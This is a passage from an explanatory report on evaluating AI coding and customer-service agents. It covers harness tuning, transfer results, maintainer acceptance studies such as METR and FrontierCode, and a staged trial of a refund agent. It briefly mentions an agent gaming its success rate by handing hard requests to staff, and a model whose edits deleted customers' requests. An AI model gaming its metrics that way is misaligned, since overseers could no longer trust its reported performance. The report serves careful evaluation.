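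Changes to code may be safer than written advice. Park and colleagues found that code changes and advice fixed failures about equally often (55% and 58%), but advice caused new failures about twice as often (17% compared with 8%). Code changes can still do harm if they apply too widely. When the researchers removed the safeguards from their tuning program, the program added a tool for progress messages and forced the agent to use it instead of the ordinary message tool. The failure rate on tasks that the original harness had solved rose from 8% to 22%.

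Advice about a particular task is unlikely to help with others. Zhang and colleagues therefore ban edits that name a task, a test or a function from the code under repair. Their program must also check whether an edit would help with a software library it has never seen. This check rules out an instruction to accept one more file format, but allows an instruction to count how many parts of a program use a wrong value before deciding where to correct it.

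With this rule, tuning raised GPT-5.4's held-out score from 51.6% to 58.4%. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement is due to the rule, because it didn't include a run of the same loop without the rule. AHE, a tuning program without such a ban, reached 54.7%, but it differs in other ways too.

More varied development tasks also seem to help. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TransHarness*, tuned a coding harness on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and tested it on DeepSWE, whose tasks come from a different source. The result depended on how many tasks they had used for tuning:

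| Tasks used for tuning | Change on DeepSWE, in points |
|---|---|
| 25 | −3.2 |
| 50 | −2.4 |
| 75 | +1.2 |
| 100 | +3.2 |

The individual figures are uncertain, but other experiments support the same conclusion. Mehta and colleagues found that second and third passes over the same 363 tasks brought no improvement and eventually made their model worse. Yu and colleagues compared two models that had the same initial training stage, one then trained on tasks within a single service and the other on tasks that link several. On $\tau^2$-Bench, the single-service model scored 8.8% and the linked-task model scored 11.5%, the same as the untrained model. The single-service training therefore left the model worse at customer service, while the linked tasks only brought it back to its original score.

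A change can be worded generally and still do harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model in Xu's study, also shortened long conversation histories, but over several rounds it cut what the agent kept from 480,000 characters to 48,000. In tasks with a customer, this could delete the customer's request. Luna's average score on held-out tasks was 9.2 points lower than the original harness's. A ban on task-specific edits would not have prevented this mistake, because the edit didn't refer to any specific task.

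### Reporting transfer

A transfer result should compare the tuned agent with the same model in its original harness on each target benchmark. On question answering, the programming workflows scored only a few points below workflows tuned for it, but the model scored higher than both with no workflow. A reader could easily miss this without the comparison.

A report should give the result for each target separately, because an average can depend on one of them, as it did with BrowseComp-Plus. Readers also need to know how each target relates to the development tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) separates external benchmarks that involve the same kind of work as the tuning tasks from those that don't, such as weather forecasting. The report should also mention when a target shares tool code with the development tasks, as Toolathlon does.

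The net gain conceals how many tasks the tuned agent now fails. If $p_0$ is the original agent's success rate on the target, $r$ is the share of its failures that the tuned agent fixes, and $q$ is the share of its successes that the tuned agent breaks, then the gain is

$$\Delta = (1 - p_0)\,r - p_0\,q.$$

Xia, Wang and colleagues report both parts for four tuning programs. All four started with the same model and harness, which succeeded in 73.2% of runs on DeepSWE. The figures are in points of the total score.

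| Tuning program | Failures fixed | Successes broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness | +12.7 | −16.8 | −4.1 |
| Self-Harness | +13.3 | −13.0 | +0.3 |
| RRSI | +11.5 | −11.2 | +0.3 |
| TransHarness | +13.0 | −9.7 | +3.2 |

The programs fixed similar numbers of failures and differed mainly in how many successes they turned into failures. TransHarness, the researchers' own program, adds reminders that direct the agent back to the current task's requirements, but only in certain situations. Some of the changes in both directions are run-to-run variation, which an evaluator can measure by rerunning the original harness as a control.

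The formula also explains why a strong agent is hard to improve. If an agent succeeds 90% of the time, a new harness that fixes 45% of its failures must break fewer than 5% of its successes to raise the success rate. If the agent succeeds 50% of the time, that limit is 45%.

Retesting old tasks also matters after later tuning. When GPT-5.6 Sol tuned its harness for two more rounds on a new benchmark, its score rose 2.5 points there but fell an average of 2.7 points across the original five benchmarks. On GAIA2, the score fell from 47% to 38% because one new rule made a whole category of tasks impossible. The tuning rounds had included 20 old tasks to prevent such losses, but none from that category.

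Uncertainty estimates should cover both the choice of tasks and the variation between tuning runs. Xu repeated the first stage of tuning with GPT-5.6 Sol three times, and the average held-out scores were within one point of each other. But scores improved every time on only two of the five benchmarks, so a single tuning run could have been misleading about the other three.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop's owner also runs a travel agency and tries the refund workflow on 100 airline requests. The agent succeeds on 50 without the workflow and 56 with it, because the workflow fixes 14 failures but breaks 8 successes. The gain is 6 points, with an approximate 95% interval of −3 to 15. Before the agency uses the workflow, someone should read the 8 new failures, especially if they include refunds that the airline's rules forbid.

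## From passing tests to acceptance in real work

All the tests so far rely on a grader, but the people who receive an agent's work may want things the grader doesn't check. For example, the shop's accountant may need a reason recorded for every return, even though the customer gets the right refund without one. Programming has the best evidence on how much this matters, because software projects keep records of what reviewers asked for, which changes they accepted and which they later undid.

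### Fixes that work but break a rule

Reviewers of a bug fix often ask for more than a working program. The fix may also have to keep older programs running or produce an error message users can understand. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents meet such conditions. The researchers collected requests from real code reviews and had a language model plant bugs in other Python projects where similar requests would make sense. In one task, a program must raise an error when someone exports an unsupported type of data, and the message must name that type.

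Each task has two hidden sets of tests, one for the bug and one for the reviewer's condition. The researchers kept a task only if they had one solution that passed both sets and another that fixed the bug but broke the condition. Four models attempted all 303 tasks in the same harness, with the condition included in their instructions. They fixed the bug in 644 runs, but in 221 of those (34.3%) they broke the condition. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four, broke the condition in 67 of its 227 working fixes.

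When the instructions left out the extra condition, about half of the working fixes violated it. Stating the condition therefore helped, but it also seemed to make the bugs harder to fix. GPT-5.4-mini fixed the bug in 71.6% of tasks without the condition in the instructions and 61.7% with it. Each model ran only once per task in each setup, so some of that drop may be chance.

The researchers chose tasks in which a natural fix could break the rule, so the 34.3% is not an estimate for ordinary programming. But they also left out requests about naming, formatting and documentation, which a program can't easily test and a reviewer may still insist on. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found almost no association between passing a benchmark's tests and following a project's design rules. Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, was at most 0.11 for the agents it tested.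 If that holds more widely, test scores are little help in choosing an agent that follows the rules.

### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers decide which changes enter an open-source project. The evaluation organization METR (2026) asked four maintainers from three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 changes written by five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. Of these changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written a change, and they had to accept it or explain what was wrong.

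The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. Maintainers evidently disagree with one another, or change their standards. METR therefore divided the acceptance rate for AI changes by 0.68, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. The models scored 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the solutions that pass the tests.

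The adjustment is rough because it relies on only 47 human changes. Their true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognized some of the old human changes. METR told them not to mind missing tests, which made the review more lenient toward the agents.

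Some rejections were about style, but others were for changes that broke other code or didn't fix the problem, which the tests had missed. OpenAI found that the tests in SWE-bench Verified also reject some good solutions. METR doesn't conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor can read the reviewer's comments and try again. METR's study didn't test how well agents respond to correction, which matters to a shop that has staff check every refund.

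### FrontierCode

Maintainers' time is scarce, so Cognition, the company that sells Devin, tried to build a benchmark that reflects their judgement. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks from their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. For every task, the maintainer lists blockers, which are faults that would make them refuse a change, and less important quality criteria. Programs check some of these and a language model judges others. A solution with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets.

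One task asks the agent to write a new function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed where the function sends its output, the first line would go to the new destination and the rest to the old one, so the maintainer had made this a blocker.

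Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, requires larger changes than the previous version, has 43% more blockers and gives less guidance. For example, a request may describe a bug in one place when the same bug exists elsewhere, and a thorough agent is expected to fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 led at launch with 45.5%, down from 54.6% on the previous version, while Gemini 4 Argon fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1%, compared with 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra and 41.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The comparison between Fable and Carbon isn't even, because Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable at a much higher setting.

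Fable's score of 49.1% may differ from the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. Solutions without a blocking fault can still lose points for quality, so the share of solutions with no such fault is at least 49.1%. The benchmark also applies criteria that maintainers wrote in advance instead of having a maintainer review each solution, and these criteria may be stricter than maintainers' everyday decisions. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change that the project merged, often because auditors had found flaws in the original. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of human work that had previously been merged, so a score for human programmers would help readers judge how far 49.1% is from professional practice.

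### A company that doubled its pull requests

Benchmarks like these still use tasks that somebody selected. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead followed the ordinary work of 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

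AI may not have caused all of this increase. To estimate its share, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose use of AI stayed the same over those months. By their main estimate, AI had raised output by a factor of 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. The rest of the increase was shared by all developers over the same period. AI may also have caused that part, for instance through automatic reviewers, but the researchers can't tell from the data. The average gain after a developer first adopted AI ranged from 14% to 42%, depending on the statistical method.

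The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the company got much more work done at the same quality.

The company had also changed how it accepted work. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled, and the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%, while automatic reviews rose from 19% to 84%. A pull request merged in 2026 had therefore gone through a different review process from one merged in 2024. Reversals are a better signal of quality than merges because they come later, but they don't reveal faults that nobody has noticed or working code that will be hard to maintain. The researchers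 found no evidence of a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out that quality suffered.

More code may also not lead to more useful software. The researchers acknowledge that their figures don't measure how much the added code accomplished. Somebody still has to decide what to build, check it and put it into a product, so when one step speeds up, work piles up at the next. Judging the refund agent by the number of closed conversations would be the equivalent mistake, because the shop could close twice as many and have more customers write back the following week because their money never came.

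### Why the users' impressions aren't enough

METR's randomized trial of early 2025 gives the shop good reason to distrust its staff's opinion of whether the agent helps. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20%. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a 95% interval from about 2% to 39%.

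A developer does each task only once, with AI or without it, so never sees how long the other way would have taken. Watching an agent produce code quickly is also more memorable than the minutes spent waiting for it and repairing what it wrote. The same goes for a staff member who watches the agent draft a refund in ten seconds and then spends four minutes checking it.

The 19% figure is out of date. It describes tools from February to June 2025, used by a small group who knew their projects extremely well. METR began a larger trial in August 2025. By the time it reported on the trial in February 2026, 57 developers had completed more than 800 tasks. Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

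METR considered these new estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did join held back tasks for the same reason. The tasks most likely to show a large gain were therefore missing. Some developers also ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long any one task had taken. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, and set out to redesign the experiment.

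The age of the code may partly explain why the two kinds of study found different results. At the company that He, Agarwal and colleagues studied, adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. METR's developers worked on mature projects, where the early tools would have had the most trouble.

### What records from real use can't settle

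Field data come from the right task distribution, so nobody has to guess which bugs a company's developers will meet or how customers will word their complaints. But the data cover only the work that people chose to give the agent. With the invented success rates from the shop's ordinary month, staff who pass on only the plain returns will see the agent succeed 95% of the time, although it would succeed on only 81.5% of all requests. The agent's recorded success rate rises as staff get better at spotting difficult cases and handling those themselves.

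The records also mix the agent's work with people's corrections. Customers had merged two thirds of Devin's pull requests by late 2025, but a merged change may have gone through several rounds of comments and a final edit by hand. The merge rate is fair evidence of what the agent and its users can do together, but not of what the agent would do without them.

Models also change during data collection, so a two-year average may describe an agent that nobody uses any more. Three important models were released while He, Agarwal and colleagues were collecting data. They couldn't isolate any one model's effect because everyone gained access at the same time, and after the last release only 36 developers were still working without AI and could serve as a comparison.

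The gap between passing tests and being accepted surely exists outside software too, since any grader checks only part of what the recipient wants. METR expects similar gaps on benchmarks of other professional work. But we can't assume the size of the gap, whether the 24 points or the 34.3%, holds for refunds, because refund rules are fewer and easier to write down than the conventions of a large program.

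In other ways, programming is the easier case, because code usually goes through tests and a reviewer before anyone depends on it, and a project can reverse a bad change in minutes. The shop may never learn of its mistakes, since a customer who received too much money may not mention it and one who was wrongly refused may just shop elsewhere. Recipients can also accept faulty work, as Apple did when it approved the app with the invented phone number in one of the open-world evaluations. The shop will therefore have to create the records that software projects keep routinely.

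### A staged trial of the refund workflow

If the workflow has done well on held-out requests, the shop can give it real work in stages, increasing its freedom only when the previous stage has gone well.

| Stage | Who decides | What the shop learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Staff, who don't see the agent's proposal | How often the agent would have decided correctly on ordinary traffic | The customer never talks to the agent |
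| Approval | The agent proposes, and staff approve or correct | How much correction it needs, and how long that takes | Busy staff may approve everything |
| Limited use | The agent, for a random share of requests below $100 | Whether customers fare as well as they do with staff | Rare, expensive errors may not appear |
| Wider use | The agent, with random audits | Whether the results last | Requests, rules and models change |

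Before the first stage, the shop writes down which requests are eligible, what counts as a correct result, and which errors would stop the trial. For example, paying the wrong person might stop the trial at once, while a clumsy explanation would only be logged.

In the shadow stage, staff decisions are a convenient standard, but staff make mistakes too. When the agent and a staff member disagree, a supervisor should judge both decisions without knowing which is the agent's. The supervisor should also check some cases where the two agree, in case both have misread the same rule.

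During the approval stage, the shop has to log the agent's first proposal separately from the final refund. If staff correct a proposed refund from $61.20 to $54.04, the agent has failed even though the customer receives the right amount. The shop should also log the time staff spend checking, which may cancel out what the agent saves. To find out whether staff still read the proposals, the shop can insert a few it knows are wrong and count how many they catch.

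During limited use, the shop should randomly assign eligible requests to the agent or to staff as they arrive. Staff then can't keep the hard ones for themselves, and the two groups of customers will be alike on average. A request that the agent hands over to a person still counts in the agent's group, because otherwise the agent could improve its results by handing over hard requests. The shop then compares correct refunds, repeat complaints and total cost per request, including staff time. If staff get 97% right and the agent 95%, the shop needs about 1,500 requests in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

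For every failure, the log should record the trajectory, the kind of request, the versions of the model and harness, the money involved, how somebody discovered the error and how long that took. Errors found only through complaints are a biased sample, since customers rarely complain about being overpaid, so the shop also has to audit some refunds at random. If the agent handles 2,000 refunds and an audit of 100 finds no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 3%, or about 60 wrong refunds. The shop has to decide whether that many errors would be acceptable before it stops checking the rest.

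The failures are also the best material for improving the workflow, but the repaired workflow is a new one, and the shop has to test it again before letting it act without approval. The same applies when the shop switches to another model. The shop needn't start from nothing each time, because it can replay the logged requests first and then return to the approval stage for a few hundred new ones. If 299 proposals in a row were free of serious errors, the shop could rule out a serious-error rate above 1% for that version, provided the requests were a random sample of its traffic.
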